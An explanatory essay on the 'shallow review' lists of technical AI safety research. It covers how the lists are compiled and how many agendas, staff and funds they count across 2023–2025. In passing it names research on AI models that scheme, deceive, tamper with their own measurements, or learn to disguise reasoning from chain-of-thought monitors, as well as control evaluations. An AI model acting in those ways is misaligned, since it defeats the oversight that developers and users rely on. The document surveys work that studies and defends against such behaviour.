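# The shallow reviews of AI safety: how many research agendas are active, and how many people work on them

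## What the shallow reviews are and how they are made

The shallow reviews are yearly lists of current research in technical AI safety, the field that tries to keep very capable AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. Gavin Leech, a researcher and forecaster, started the series in 2023 with a co-author who posts as Stag. Each edition splits the field into research agendas, meaning lines of research with a shared aim or method. A short entry on each agenda covers what the work is, why its proponents expect it to help, who does it and what they published that year. Most entries also include a rough estimate of staffing in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job.

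The authors post the lists on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much AI safety research first appears, and on its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. They call the lists shallow because they specialise in almost none of the work and spend only an hour or two on each entry. The staffing figures are produced in that time, so anyone adding them up needs to know how the authors spend it.

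### The problem behind the first edition

Leech complained in 2023 that nobody can improve how a field uses its people and money without knowing how it uses them now. Most existing maps of the research were too old to help. Researchers had no shared picture of what everyone else was doing, which ideas their colleagues had dropped and why, or which had only changed names. Leech had entered the field five years earlier and thought the active agendas had changed completely since then. He meant the list to be searched more than read, by people who wanted to know what became of an idea they heard about at a conference, or roughly how many people were working on a topic.

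The aims have narrowed a little since. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) still aimed to show funders what others had already paid for and how much, but added that "this proves to be hard". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) no longer lists funders among its intended readers. It also no longer collects funding figures, so it gives numbers for only the people half of the original question about people and money.

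### Authors, dates and funding

Leech co-founded Arb Research, a small consultancy that works on AI and forecasting, and has a LessWrong profile under the name "technicalities". According to that profile, Leech and Stag published the first edition on 27 November 2023 and the second, with Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a user called jordine, on 29 December 2024. The third came out on 17 December 2025 as an Arb Research project, with McAleese again among its authors.

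The first edition had no funding. Its team tried to get paid afterwards and failed, according to Leech's (2024) pitch for the second edition, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*. The pitch was posted on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, and offered three versions. For $8,000, the team would put in 80 hours, skim everything, reuse the old categories and rely on readers to correct mistakes in the comments. For $13,000, they would put much more effort into checking details, and for $17,000, they would add a section on academic work and a glossy report for policy people.

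Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and makes grants through Manifund, paid the $8,000 minimum, according to *5 homegrown EA projects seeking small donors* (2024) by Manifund's Austin Chen. Nanda expected the cheap version to contain more errors than a more expensive one, but thought commenters would find most of them. Another donor gave $10,000, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $5,000 grant. Another $10,000 came later, partly for the 2025 edition. Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, was the main acknowledged funder of that edition.

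Some of the list's funders also appear on it, Nanda as a researcher and Open Philanthropy as a backer of many of the agendas. This would be a bigger worry if the reviews ranked the work, but the 2024 review says that it does not comment on quality.

### What an entry contains

A typical entry in the 2023 edition is the one for Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks. The first field is a one-sentence summary. Timaeus builds tools to detect and interpret phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in a network during training, and draws on singular learning theory (a branch of mathematical statistics), statistical physics and developmental biology. The second field, "theory of change", explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. According to the entry, structure leaves traces as it forms, and researchers can use these to work out where and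 how the network implements that structure. They might then catch deceptive tendencies early, which matters because intervening at the end of training may be hopeless.

After these come the shorter fields:

- "Some names" lists four researchers, starting with Jesse Hoogland.
- "Estimated # FTEs" is 10.
- "Some outputs in 2023" links to work on phase transitions and on singular models, with a pointer to a related project at another group, EleutherAI.
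- "Critiques" has three links, one of them labelled "self".
- "Funded by" is Manifund, and "Resources" is $145,000.

Another line lists five criteria that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed for judging AI projects: trustworthy command, closure, opsec, common good and alignment mindset. Leech scored nobody on them and deliberately left only a question mark, to remind readers how little people in the field know about one another.

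The 2024 review dropped this line as clutter and added three judgments. The first is which problem the agenda would help with if it succeeded, chosen from a list by the researcher davidad. The other two adapt a grid by Richard Ngo: how hard a version of the alignment problem the work is aimed at, and what kind of work it is. Timaeus was labelled "goals misgeneralize out of distribution" (a system pursues the wrong aims in situations unlike its training), "pessimistic" and "cognitive" (the work tries to understand a model's algorithms). The review describes these labels as best guesses. Alex Altair disagreed with two of the labels on his own 2024 entry and supplied a staffing figure of 2 FTEs averaged over the year, and the entry was changed to match.

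The 2025 entries keep the same judgments, and a companion website displays them. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) covers an agenda that uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. It lists the approach as "engineering" and the target as the average case, and estimates staffing at 2–20. The website also groups agendas by problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) puts 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 under that of building a system that accepts shutdown or modification.

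### How the authors find and check the work

In 2023 the review included an agenda if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. He guessed that the list was a couple of months behind because he does not hear about new work at parties. The two authors based the entries on public documents and, where possible, private correspondence, and they talked to a couple of dozen researchers to check the descriptions. The list depended heavily on whom Leech knew and what he read.

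The 2024 team tried to search more widely. They began with the previous year's list and set aside any agenda without public output in 2024. They put agendas and teams they knew to be inactive in a separate list, the Graveyard. To find new agendas, they collected papers from machine-learning conferences and from arXiv, the main online repository for AI papers. They also collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. Selection was less systematic than the search. The team gave its inclusion criterion as "vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them. They also did less checking than they had hoped. Leech's pitch had aimed for sign-off from more than half of the people covered, but the published method section mentions only that "some reviewers" commented on the draft.

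For 2025 the authors roughly doubled the time per entry, to about two hours, and automated much of the collecting. According to the website's page on methods, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, they took in

- every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract;
- all papers by about 120 safety researchers;
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under the heading "AI";
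- four other people's link collections, some conference pages and a year of Twitter.

The review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The team gathered about 300 links by hand, then wrote software to collect the rest, and ended up with over 3,000 candidates, though in one place they give the raw total as "2000+". A language model filtered these for relevance and assigned them to agendas. The team found that it systematically missed things, so they had it filter conservatively, then checked and reclassified the remaining candidates by hand. They also asked a model to create new categories based on the papers, but judged the results not very good.

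Ten friends in AI safety then reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The team does not say how many of the 50 replied. It thanks 34 people by name "and others" in the acknowledgments, so the response was probably decent, but some entries may have had no expert reader.

### What every edition leaves out

All three lists omit governance, policy and advocacy. Leech excluded them in 2023 because he said such work naturally gets attention, but the 2024 review acknowledged that the omission had become more serious. The 2025 list of exclusions is longer and includes work on misuse, AI rights, general capability tests, technical standards and secure data centres. An engineer who works full time on protecting a data centre against model theft is therefore not counted, however much that work lowers the overall risk.

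The reviews also leave out secret work, such as safety research that companies never publish. Since 2024 they have used only public information, which they say makes them inaccurate by an unknown amount. They also tend to miss early, exploratory research that has no paper or manifesto yet.

Coverage has improved most for academic work that does not call itself safety. Leech did not look for it in 2023. Later reviews used keyword searches to find it, but these miss work that uses other terms. The 2025 list included "steerability" because some academics prefer it to "alignment", and there are presumably other terms that nobody thought to add. Searching for "alignment" also returned papers on sequence indexing, which the team had to filter out.

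### Errors, and the authors' warnings about them

Leech warned in 2023 that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims and asked readers to point them out. Readers found some. The post listed $86,000 from a funder called Lightspeed for Victor Levoso's one-person interpretability project, but Levoso replied that no grant had ever arrived. In 2024 a researcher pointed out that their agenda, which had been on the first list, was missing from the second, and the authors restored it. These corrections depend on the right person reading the post and commenting, so large or leaderless agendas, which have no obvious owner, probably get fewer of them.

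Language models introduced a new kind of mistake. A commenter from the company AE Studio reported that the 2025 edition listed three of its outputs under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. The same entry included an invented critique with a placeholder for a web address. The review team had limited the models to one simple task at a time and said they watched the results closely, but at least one faulty entry got past them. The commenter could not tell how many others had the same fault. The wrong titles do little harm because the links work, but a newcomer may take the invented critique as evidence that someone has examined the agenda and found a problem.

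Another objection is that the lists mislead even where they are accurate. One reader advised against producing the 2024 edition at all, on the grounds that its length fools people into thinking the field has made a lot of progress. The 2024 review concedes much of this, calling itself "an exercise in quantity" and noting that "activity is not the same as progress". The 2025 review cautions that a paper's or person's absence from its list is not strong evidence that they don't matter.

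### Reception, and the state of the series in 2026

LessWrong's moderators picked the 2023 post for their curated selection. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote that posts like it "should come out every few months". Leech says that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, uses the post as a standard introduction. Nanda funded the sequel because he thought newcomers gain a good deal from a plain list of the areas worth thinking about, with the key links.

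Readers have asked more than once for something they could help maintain. In 2023, one suggested a community wiki where researchers could describe their own work, and in 2024 another proposed a public repository where researchers could submit changes to their entries. The 2025 edition partly meets these requests. Its data and code are on GitHub, and it has a spreadsheet and a website built by Ozzie Gooen and his organisation QURI, but the authors still write the entries and take corrections through comments. After publication, one author said they were thinking of updating the review in real time, but the website's methods page still describes a list that stops at 30 November 2025.

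A fourth edition is apparently on the way. In an undated Manifund comment that seems to be from 2026, Leech offered to fund it in full, with none of the money going to himself or Arb. It would be produced by "Stephen and the crew", who he says did most of the work on past editions. He expects them to redo much of the classification by hand again, because the AI-made version was so poor the year before. No 2026 edition seems to have been published by early December, which is not late for the series, so the 2025 figures remain the most recent.

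## What counts as an active agenda, and how many there are

Agendas are harder to count than people or papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls the agenda "an odd unit" because one agenda can include several teams and one researcher can work on several agendas. In 2025, Arb Research listed three things that can unify an agenda: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Any one of these is enough, so the reviewers have a lot of discretion over where one agenda ends and the next begins. They split and merged many agendas while writing the 2025 review, and they warn that the resulting scheme is specific to that year.

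The reviews list 55 entries in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 79 in 2025. These totals come from counting the entries. The only total the reviews give is about 70 agendas, for 2025.

### How an agenda differs from a team or a topic

Unlike a team or an organisation, an agenda doesn't need its own members or payroll. The 2023 review listed control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model actively worked against them, under the name of one organisation, Redwood Research. Redwood also had a second entry, on models that tamper with the measurements used to judge them. By 2025 the first entry was called "Control" and listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) alongside Redwood.

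A topic such as deception is broader than an agenda, and the 2025 edition spreads deception over at least four agendas. These include looking for signs of lying inside the model, reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, testing whether models deceive at all, and testing whether they scheme (hide a long-term aim while pretending to comply). Each counts as an agenda mainly because it has its own theory of change.

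*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, appears in that edition under OpenAI and under three separate agendas. In 2023 Leech had aimed to put each piece of work in one place, but Arb Research lets people and papers appear in several. Adding up the staff of each entry can therefore count the same person more than once.

### Hard cases

Steven Byrnes works more or less alone on how the brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope that AI developers could adapt some of them. His work meets all of the reviews' tests for an agenda except size. It has an aim, a method and a published plan, and it has been unusually stable. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the same main threat model as in 2019, when the work was a hobby blog. The 2025 entry names only Byrnes but lists papers and posts by several other people, so the agenda is slightly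 larger than his own work.

The 2023 and 2024 editions gave Anthropic as a whole a summary and a theory of change, much as they did for Byrnes. Leech admitted that organisations that pursue many approaches are awkward to fit into a list of topics. The 2025 entry on Anthropic lists 13 safety teams, whose work ranges from interpretability to model welfare, and gives no single theory of change. The entry is a directory of the company, and much of the teams' work appears again under the agendas.

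Iterative alignment, the adjustment of models by training on judgments of their output, has no leader or manifesto. Leech wrote in 2023 that it was not really an agenda, and that he had not seen any of the labs state the theory of change he attributed to them. The 2024 entry is labelled "Non-agenda". But in 2025 Arb Research uses it as an example of an agenda, at the "leaderless and unselfconscious" end of the range, and divides it into six parts. Each part has a description, but probably not all of them have their own rationale. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers one part, which involves prompting mild misbehaviour in training so that it does not spread into worse behaviour. Its theory of change just repeats the assumptions behind iterative alignment in general, such as that alignment is easier than the capabilities people worry about.

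"Eliciting model anomalies" was the other entry that the reviewers said was not an agenda. It covered the search for odd behaviour such as the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The reviewers described this search as an input to other people's theories. The 2025 review listed much the same work as "model psychopathology", with named researchers, a funder and an argument that studying such faults could help explain how models think, as the study of aphasia has helped explain human language. The work may have become more organised, but the reviewers also changed what they called it.

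### The count by category

The counts below include each block of text that has its own description, even when the authors say it is not an agenda, but exclude headings that only group other blocks.

| Category | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Understand existing models | 12 | 12 | – |
| Control the thing | 13 | 11 | – |
| Black-box safety | – | – | 25 |
| White-box safety | – | – | 14 |
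| Evals | – | – | 12 |
| Safety by design (2024) or by construction (2025) | – | 1 | 3 |
| Make AI solve it | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Theory | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Multi-agent first | – | – | 6 |
| **Subtotal** | **49** | **46** | **74** |
| Labs (2023, 2025) or miscellaneous (2024) | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| **Total** | **55** | **61** | **79** |

Other reasonable rules would change these numbers slightly. Activation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to steer its output, has two entries in 2023, and counting it once leaves 48 agendas outside the labs that year. The 2024 edition has a block on OpenAI's teams with no summary, and counting it would make the total 62. The total already includes an entry whose summary is just a question mark. For 2025, treating iterative alignment as one agenda instead of six lowers the subtotal from 74 to 69. Either number fits the 2025 edition's "about 70", which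 suggests that this figure leaves out the five labs.

The subtotal is a better guide than the total to the number of agendas, and the two changed differently. The subtotal fell slightly in 2024 and then rose by 28. Half of that rise comes from splitting two areas into more entries: iterative alignment went from one entry to six, and evals (tests of what models can do and how they behave) from three to twelve.

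The entries also vary a lot in size. Capability evals and AGI metrics each count as one agenda, but Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) has 34 papers under capability evals and 5 under AGI metrics, which are attempts to measure progress towards full human-level generality.

### What the new categories do to comparisons

The first two editions sorted work mainly by purpose, with one category for understanding models and another for controlling them. Arb Research replaced that split with one based on access, separating black-box work, which deals mostly with a model's training and behaviour, from white-box work, which looks at what happens inside it. It also gave evals their own section because they had grown so large by then.

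The new division between black-box and white-box safety is not very clear. The 2025 edition files steering, which manipulates a model's internal representations, under black-box safety, but files activation engineering, which does nearly the same thing, under white-box safety. It also counts unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as black-box, though it describes it as a mixture. Adding up the new categories does not recover the old ones, because parts of "control" and "understanding" are now in both.

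Some categories have fewer entries because work was moved to other categories. Theory went from 18 entries in 2023 to 9 in 2025, but the 2023 figure included work on cooperation between AI systems, most of which would now come under "multi-agent first". The two categories together have 15 entries in 2025. Research on AI systems that can prove their actions safe has been in a different category every year: theory in 2023, control in 2024 and safety by construction in 2025.

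Organisations cause a similar problem. The 2024 review put 15 organisations or their programmes, including two government institutes, in a miscellaneous category. It said that much of the "juiciest work" was there, and doubted its own classification scheme for that reason. In the 2025 edition, the only organisations with their own entries are the five large AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had its own entry in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it is one of the names under capability evals. Some of the work that raised the 2025 subtotal was therefore already listed in 2024, in a row that the subtotal excludes.

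### Splitting an agenda: interpretability

Reclassification can account for much of a rise in the number of entries, as it does in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Interpretability and the study of how networks learn together had 8 entries in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

The largest entry in 2023 was "ambitious mech interp", the complete reconstruction of a model's algorithms from the bottom up. By 2024 the equivalent entry was a catch-all, with a note that most researchers were not attempting a complete reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separately understandable features, had gained their own entry. The 2025 review added more entries, including one for model diffing, which studies what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and one for data attribution, which traces a behaviour to particular training examples.

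Two of the 14 entries, activation engineering and lie detection, moved from the old control category. Without them, the count rose from 9 in 2024 to 12. Entries named after organisations were also merged into broader ones. Simplex, a small group that studies how models represent what they need to predict the future, had its own entry in 2024, but a year later it was one of several names under "representation structure and geometry".

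At least one of the new divisions looks hasty. "Pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools to immediate safety problems, and "other interpretability" list the same ten people in the same order. One of them is the philosopher David Chalmers, whose listed paper is under "other". The pragmatic agenda was probably split from the "other" category, and the names and staffing estimate copied across.

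### How agendas leave the list

An agenda can drop out because its researchers published nothing that year. The 2025 edition has a short list of such cases, which the authors believe are still active. One is a project by the startup Conjecture to build AI out of parts whose reasoning people can follow. The Graveyard lists work that has stopped. In 2024 it included the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had turned to governance. It also included David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, but Krueger had moved to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and his new lab there was among the live entries.

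When agendas are merged or renamed, entries disappear from the list even though the work continues. Leech wrote in 2023 that he hoped two projects on provable safety would join up, and the 2024 edition combined them as "guaranteed safe AI". Iterative alignment was listed as "prosaic alignment" in the first edition, but the authors dropped that name because they thought the people it covered would not endorse it. Byrnes's work was listed first as "social-instinct AGI" and later as "brainlike-AGI safety".

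An agenda can also become active again. The 2023 review listed Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant making a model think out loud and using what it wrote to catch bad intentions. In 2024 it was on the list of agendas with no public output. In 2025 the idea returned as "chain of thought monitoring", with 17 listed outputs and support from three large labs. The 2023 entry suggested penalising dangerous-looking reasoning in training, but the 2025 entry warns that training pressure may teach models to disguise it.

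Readers disputed two decisions in the 2024 review. One was the omission of Byrnes's agenda, which had been on the first list and was still producing work. After Byrnes pointed this out in a comment, the authors restored the entry, raising the total from 60 to 61. An agenda can therefore be missing from the list by mistake.

The other dispute was about Superalignment, a team OpenAI had set up to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put the team's name in the Graveyard but kept a live entry for the agenda. A reader asked whether the team itself had gone too, citing press reports that OpenAI had dissolved it and that its leaders had left. The reader had also seen no new OpenAI work towards the team's stated goal. A co-author replied that a related effort continued under another OpenAI team and that people elsewhere were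 pursuing the idea. The reader then agreed that the agenda was alive.

That is a fair reading of the review's definition, since an agenda can outlive any team, but it made the entry misleading for readers interested in OpenAI. The 2025 edition is clearer. It reports no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI and lists some work on automating alignment research under iterative alignment.

### How many agendas survive

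In 2023 Leech said that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. The lists began too late to check that claim directly, but they can be used to measure change over the next two years. Of the 49 entries outside the labs category in 2023, 12 were still there in 2025 under the same or nearly the same name. About 15 more have a recognisable successor, such as chain of thought monitoring. The other 22 or so have no separate entry, though some of their researchers and ideas appear elsewhere. These matches are judgment calls, and a stricter reader might reject several of the successors.

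On this count, a little over half of the agendas survived two years. At that rate, slightly under a quarter would be left after five, so most of a five-year-old list would be out of date, though "completely" is too strong. The rate may well slow, because agendas that have lasted two years are probably more likely than average to keep going.

MIRI's case is also evidence against a complete change in the agendas. Its researchers were working on agent foundations, the mathematics of what an agent is, well before Leech entered the field. The team went into the Graveyard in 2024, but the 2025 edition lists "agent foundations" as a live entry and names two former members of the team, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, under it.

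One-person projects were nearly as likely as the rest to have a successor in 2025. Nine of the 49 entries in 2023 named a single researcher, and four of those had a successor, including Byrnes's. The five without one included Levoso's interpretability project and Rubi Hudson's work on stopping AI systems from manipulating the events they predict.

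## How many people and how much money the reviews count

None of the three editions gives a staffing total, but most entries include an estimate. Adding these up gives about 500 full-time equivalents for 2023, between 550 and 1,350 for 2024, and between 1,140 and 2,870 for 2025. These sums leave out iterative alignment, which is so large that it would dominate the totals. They also count some people several times and miss others.

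### What the staffing estimates are

Each figure is a guess based mostly on public information. The authors don't explain how they reached it, so a reader can't tell whether a "10" comes from counting the people on a team's website or from a general impression. Leech's list gave a giant company and a lone researcher the same kind of entry, and he included the figures because he thought staffing and funding "might be a reasonable proxy" for the difference.

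An FTE estimate can be much smaller than the number of people listed with it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names five people in its entry on attempts to describe mathematically the boundary between an agent and its environment, but estimates their combined work at 0.5 FTEs.

The reviews switched from point estimates to mostly ranges after the first edition. In 2023, 41 entries had a number, and all but one were point estimates, although 15 had a question mark attached, such as "80?" for ambitious mech interp. Another 12 entries had only a question mark, and two had no staffing line. The 2024 edition mostly used broad ranges, with 21 entries at 1–10 and 13 at 10–50. Eight more were open-ended, such as "100+" for capability and safety evals. In 2025, Arb Research used a greater variety of ranges, such as 5–20 for model psychopathology and 50–150 for synthetic data (training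 models on AI-written examples of good behaviour).

Ranges reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they are less useful for Leech's purpose because a range of 1–10 could describe either a lone researcher or a fair-sized group.

### Adding up the entries

The sums below count open-ended figures as their minimum, so "100+" becomes 100, and question marks and blanks as zero. Halves are rounded up.

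| Category, without iterative alignment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Understand existing models | 190 | 259–496 | – |
| Control the thing | 60 | 46–104 | – |
| Black-box safety | – | – | 311–915 |
| White-box safety | – | – | 384–934 |
| Evals | – | – | 361–690 |
| Safety by design (2024) or by construction (2025) | – | 1–10 | 12–115 |
| Make AI solve it | 38 | 28–126 | 20–80 |
| Theory | 67–71 | 35–196 | 14–73 |
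| Multi-agent first | – | – | 40–65 |
| Labs (2023, 2025) or miscellaneous (2024) | 143 | 179–415 | no estimates |
| **Total FTEs** | **498–502** | **548–1,347** | **1,142–2,872** |

The 2023 total looks precise only because that edition used point estimates. The guesses behind it were no better than the later ones.

In the 2024 review, most of the gap between the low and high totals comes from two ranges. The 21 entries marked 1–10 add 21 to the low total and 210 to the high one, and the 13 entries marked 10–50 add 130 to the low total and 650 to the high one. The true total is unlikely to be at either end, because every group would have to be as small, or as large, as its range allows.

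Taking the geometric mean of each range (about 3 for 1–10 and about 22 for 10–50) gives a middle estimate of roughly 775 FTEs for 2024 and 1,700 for 2025. Ordinary midpoints give about 950 and 2,000, but using them means assuming that a typical group marked 1–10 has five or six full-time people. That seems high, since the 2024 entries with this range list between one and six people each, though the lists are not meant to be complete.

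The number of agendas in an area is a poor guide to how many people work in it. In 2025, theory had 9 of the 74 entries outside the labs (12%) but only 1–3% of the estimated staff. Its true share of staff is probably somewhat larger, because the entry on agent foundations names eight people but gives no estimate. Even so, most theory agendas are very small, while reverse engineering, which tries to work out a model's internal algorithms, has an estimated 100–200 full-time equivalents.

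### Why iterative alignment is left out

The 2023 edition estimated that about 1,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on iterative alignment, twice as many as on all the other entries together. The 2024 estimate was "1000+", and Arb Research gave ">500 in some sense" for 2025. Including these figures would raise the total FTEs to about 1,500 for 2023, 1,550–2,350 for 2024 and 1,640–3,370 for 2025.

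The 2023 total would then depend mainly on the very rough figure of 1,000. If that figure were off by a fifth, the error would be 200 people, more than there are in the whole category for understanding existing models.

It is also unclear how many of these people should count as safety researchers. AI companies need iterative alignment to sell their products, whatever they think about long-term risks. Someone who believes that such methods will be enough to align much more capable systems could reasonably count everyone working on them. The totals without iterative alignment are better for finding out how many people work on the other agendas.

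### People counted more than once

The clearest overlap in the 2023 review is between its entries for labs and for interpretability. The review estimated 80 FTEs for ambitious mech interp at Anthropic, Apollo, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and some smaller organisations. Its labs category gave 60 for Anthropic, 40 for DeepMind's alignment team and 14 for Apollo. The review names Chris Olah of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Lee Sharkey of Apollo under both their employer and interpretability.

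Removing all 114 people at those three organisations would lower the 2023 total from 500 to about 385. That probably overcorrects, because some of them did work that had no entry elsewhere, such as DeepMind's threat modelling. The 2023 review also lists activation engineering twice, with about 15 FTEs under interpretability and about 20 under control. Both entries name Alex Turner and Andy Zou and list the same outputs. Counting only the larger figure would lower the total further, to about 370.

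The 2024 edition has the same problem with organisations. It names Apollo and the UK's AISI under capability and safety evals, and each also has its own entry with 10–50 FTEs. The miscellaneous total includes 80 people at OpenAI. The edition puts that number in quotation marks and warns that it "includes lots working on bad-words prevention and copyright-violation prevention". The number comes from a block that has no summary and that the count of 61 entries leaves out. Without it, the total is 468–1,267.

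Arb Research gave no estimates for the five large AI companies in 2025, so the total counts their staff only in the estimates for agendas. But the agendas overlap more with each other. Nanda is named under five that have staffing estimates: lie detection, model diffing, concept monitoring, pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability. The last two name the same people and are each estimated at 30–60, so one of those estimates should probably be subtracted from the total. The other overlaps wouldn't inflate the total if the authors had divided each person's time between agendas, but they don't describe doing this.

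Some of the 2025 estimates also look high for the amount of work listed. Mild optimisation, which tries to build systems that settle for good enough instead of maximising a goal, is estimated at 10–50 FTEs. Its entry lists no researchers and only four outputs, three of them by Roland Pihlakas, alone or with a co-author. Google DeepMind, which is listed as a funder, may have unpublished work, but even ten full-time people would still be surprising.

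### People the sums miss

Entries with a question mark in place of a headcount add zero to the totals, although people are usually working on them. In 2023 these entries included red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), DeepMind's work on scalable oversight, and reward learning. The reward learning entry listed a budget of $12.2 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, so CHAI clearly had staff.

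The largest gap in the 2024 edition's estimates is Google DeepMind's safety team, which has only a question mark. In the 2025 edition, the agendas without estimates are character training, model specifications, assistance games, debate and agent foundations. For the five companies, the 2025 edition gives only upper limits on the share of staff in safety teams, ranging from 5% to 1%. It doesn't give the companies' total staff numbers, so converting these limits into numbers of people requires another source.

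Treating "100+" as 100 also makes the sums too low, so even the high totals are not upper limits. In 2025 this affects the large areas of capability evals, red-teaming and safeguards (the filters and monitors that companies put around a deployed model). The sums also leave out volunteers. In 2023 EleutherAI, an open research group, had about 12 FTEs plus some 50 part-time volunteers, who would add 5 FTEs if each gave half a day a week.

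The number of academics and company researchers missing from the lists altogether is harder to guess. It could exceed the number of duplicate entries, but the reviews don't include enough information to tell. Among the people the reviews do cover, double counting is probably a larger error in 2025 than missing estimates, because most agendas have an estimate and the same researchers appear repeatedly.

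### Corrections from the people listed

At least two groups corrected their staffing figures in the comments, but even someone inside a group may be unable to give a single number. A member of the causal foundations group, which uses causal models to understand agents, put its size in 2023 at 4–8 full-timers, depending on how one counted "small-to-medium slices of time from various PhD students". Leech agreed to change the entry, and 4–8 is the only range in the 2023 edition.

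Alex Altair gave a more exact figure for his own group, now called Dovetail. His figure of 2 replaced the range of 1–10 in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, which raises the low total by 1 and lowers the high total by 8. If most groups marked 1–10 are about this size, the real total is nearer the low end, but one group is not much evidence.

Another commenter found that the 2024 spreadsheet had two rows with mostly the same data for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit. One row used the full name and the other the abbreviation. The post lists CAIS only once, so the totals above are unaffected, but anyone who added up the spreadsheet would have counted an extra 10–50 FTEs and $9.8 million.

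Victor Levoso suspected that the $86,000 listed as his funding was someone else's. His project was counted as 1 FTE, but he still had no funding. Someone using the list to find neglected work would have wrongly concluded that his project was funded.

### Why the funding figures do not add up

The 2023 edition had a "Resources" field, which the authors filled with whatever they could find. Entries range from $33,200 for Rubi Hudson's one-person project to "many millions" for ambitious mechanistic interpretability and "some large fraction of the AI industry" for iterative alignment. The dollar amounts add up to about $280 million, and there is another £53 million.

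Most of the dollar total comes from two rough figures, $100 million for Anthropic and $100 million of computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team. The OpenAI figure was a commitment, not money already spent. A reader of the 2024 edition later pointed to press coverage in which Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, claimed that OpenAI had not been keeping its promises on computing power.

The smaller amounts can't simply be added together either. CHAI's $12.2 million is from 2021, and the $1.5 million for FAR AI, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems robust, is its income for 2022. Redwood Research's whole budget of $5.3 million appears under both of its agendas, so a sum counts it twice. CAIS's whole budget of $10.6 million appears under a single agenda on detecting deception.

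*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* replaced this field with a narrower one, "Publicly-announced funding 2023-4". Only 25 of the 61 entries have an amount. These include:

- $10,260,827 for FAR AI
- $9,800,854 for CAIS
- $4,885,349 for Apollo
- $4 billion for Anthropic, with the note "safety fraction unknown"

The dollar amounts add up to $4.1 billion, but nearly all of that is investment in Anthropic, a company that mainly builds and sells AI models. The other entries total about $98 million. The overall figure therefore depends on how much of Anthropic's money one counts as safety spending, and the review gives no basis for choosing a share. Counting 1% would add $40 million to the other entries, while counting 10% would add $400 million, four times their total.

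The figures for nonprofits are better, but they also cover whole organisations. The figures for CAIS, for example, include its campaigning for safety standards and its help with drafting legislation, work that the reviews otherwise leave out. The nonprofit figures also cannot be compared with those from 2023. The first edition gives FAR AI's income for one year, while the second gives funding announced over two years, a figure almost seven times as large.

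The totals are also less reliable because some entries give no figure or only a minimum. Google DeepMind's safety team has no funding figure because Google funds it internally and doesn't announce the amount. The entry for assistance games, which study how an AI system can learn what a person wants while helping them, lists "10+" FTEs and funding of ">$1500". That minimum is correct, but it wouldn't cover a day's pay for ten researchers. Grants from public funders are much easier to find than salaries paid by companies and universities, so the totals make the field look more dependent on philanthropy than it is.

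A few funding figures remain in the 2025 entries, although Arb Research no longer collects them. Coefficient Giving has provided over $1 million for work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally. Google DeepMind's spending in 2024 is listed as £1.3 billion, which covers the whole company, not just safety, and leaves out most of the cost of computing for its Gemini models.

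## What changes between editions can and cannot show

The 2025 edition has about four times as many links as the 2023 edition. Its staffing estimates, taking the middle of each range, add up to about 1,700 FTEs, against about 500 in 2023. These increases would show that technical AI safety more than tripled in size only if a longer list meant more research, and if the editions used the same method to estimate staffing and drew on the same sources.

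### Why the list got longer

Arb Research puts the number of links at about 200 in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. It explains the increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It does not say how much each contributed, and readers can't work that out from the link counts alone.

A rough calculation suggests that a more thorough search added more links than growth in the field did. The authors believe the field is growing by about 20% a year. If links had grown at that rate, the 2025 edition would have had about 360, so growth would explain about 60 of the 500 extra links. Researchers may also have published more per person, which would raise the 60, but probably not close to 500.

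The link counts are also inexact. The methods section of the same post gives the number included as "about 700". The post's red-teaming entry has 57 outputs, at least two of them listed twice. OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, is in both the 2024 and 2025 editions because the periods they cover overlap by about a month. These problems are small compared with a jump of 500, but they would matter to anyone trying to detect growth of 20%.

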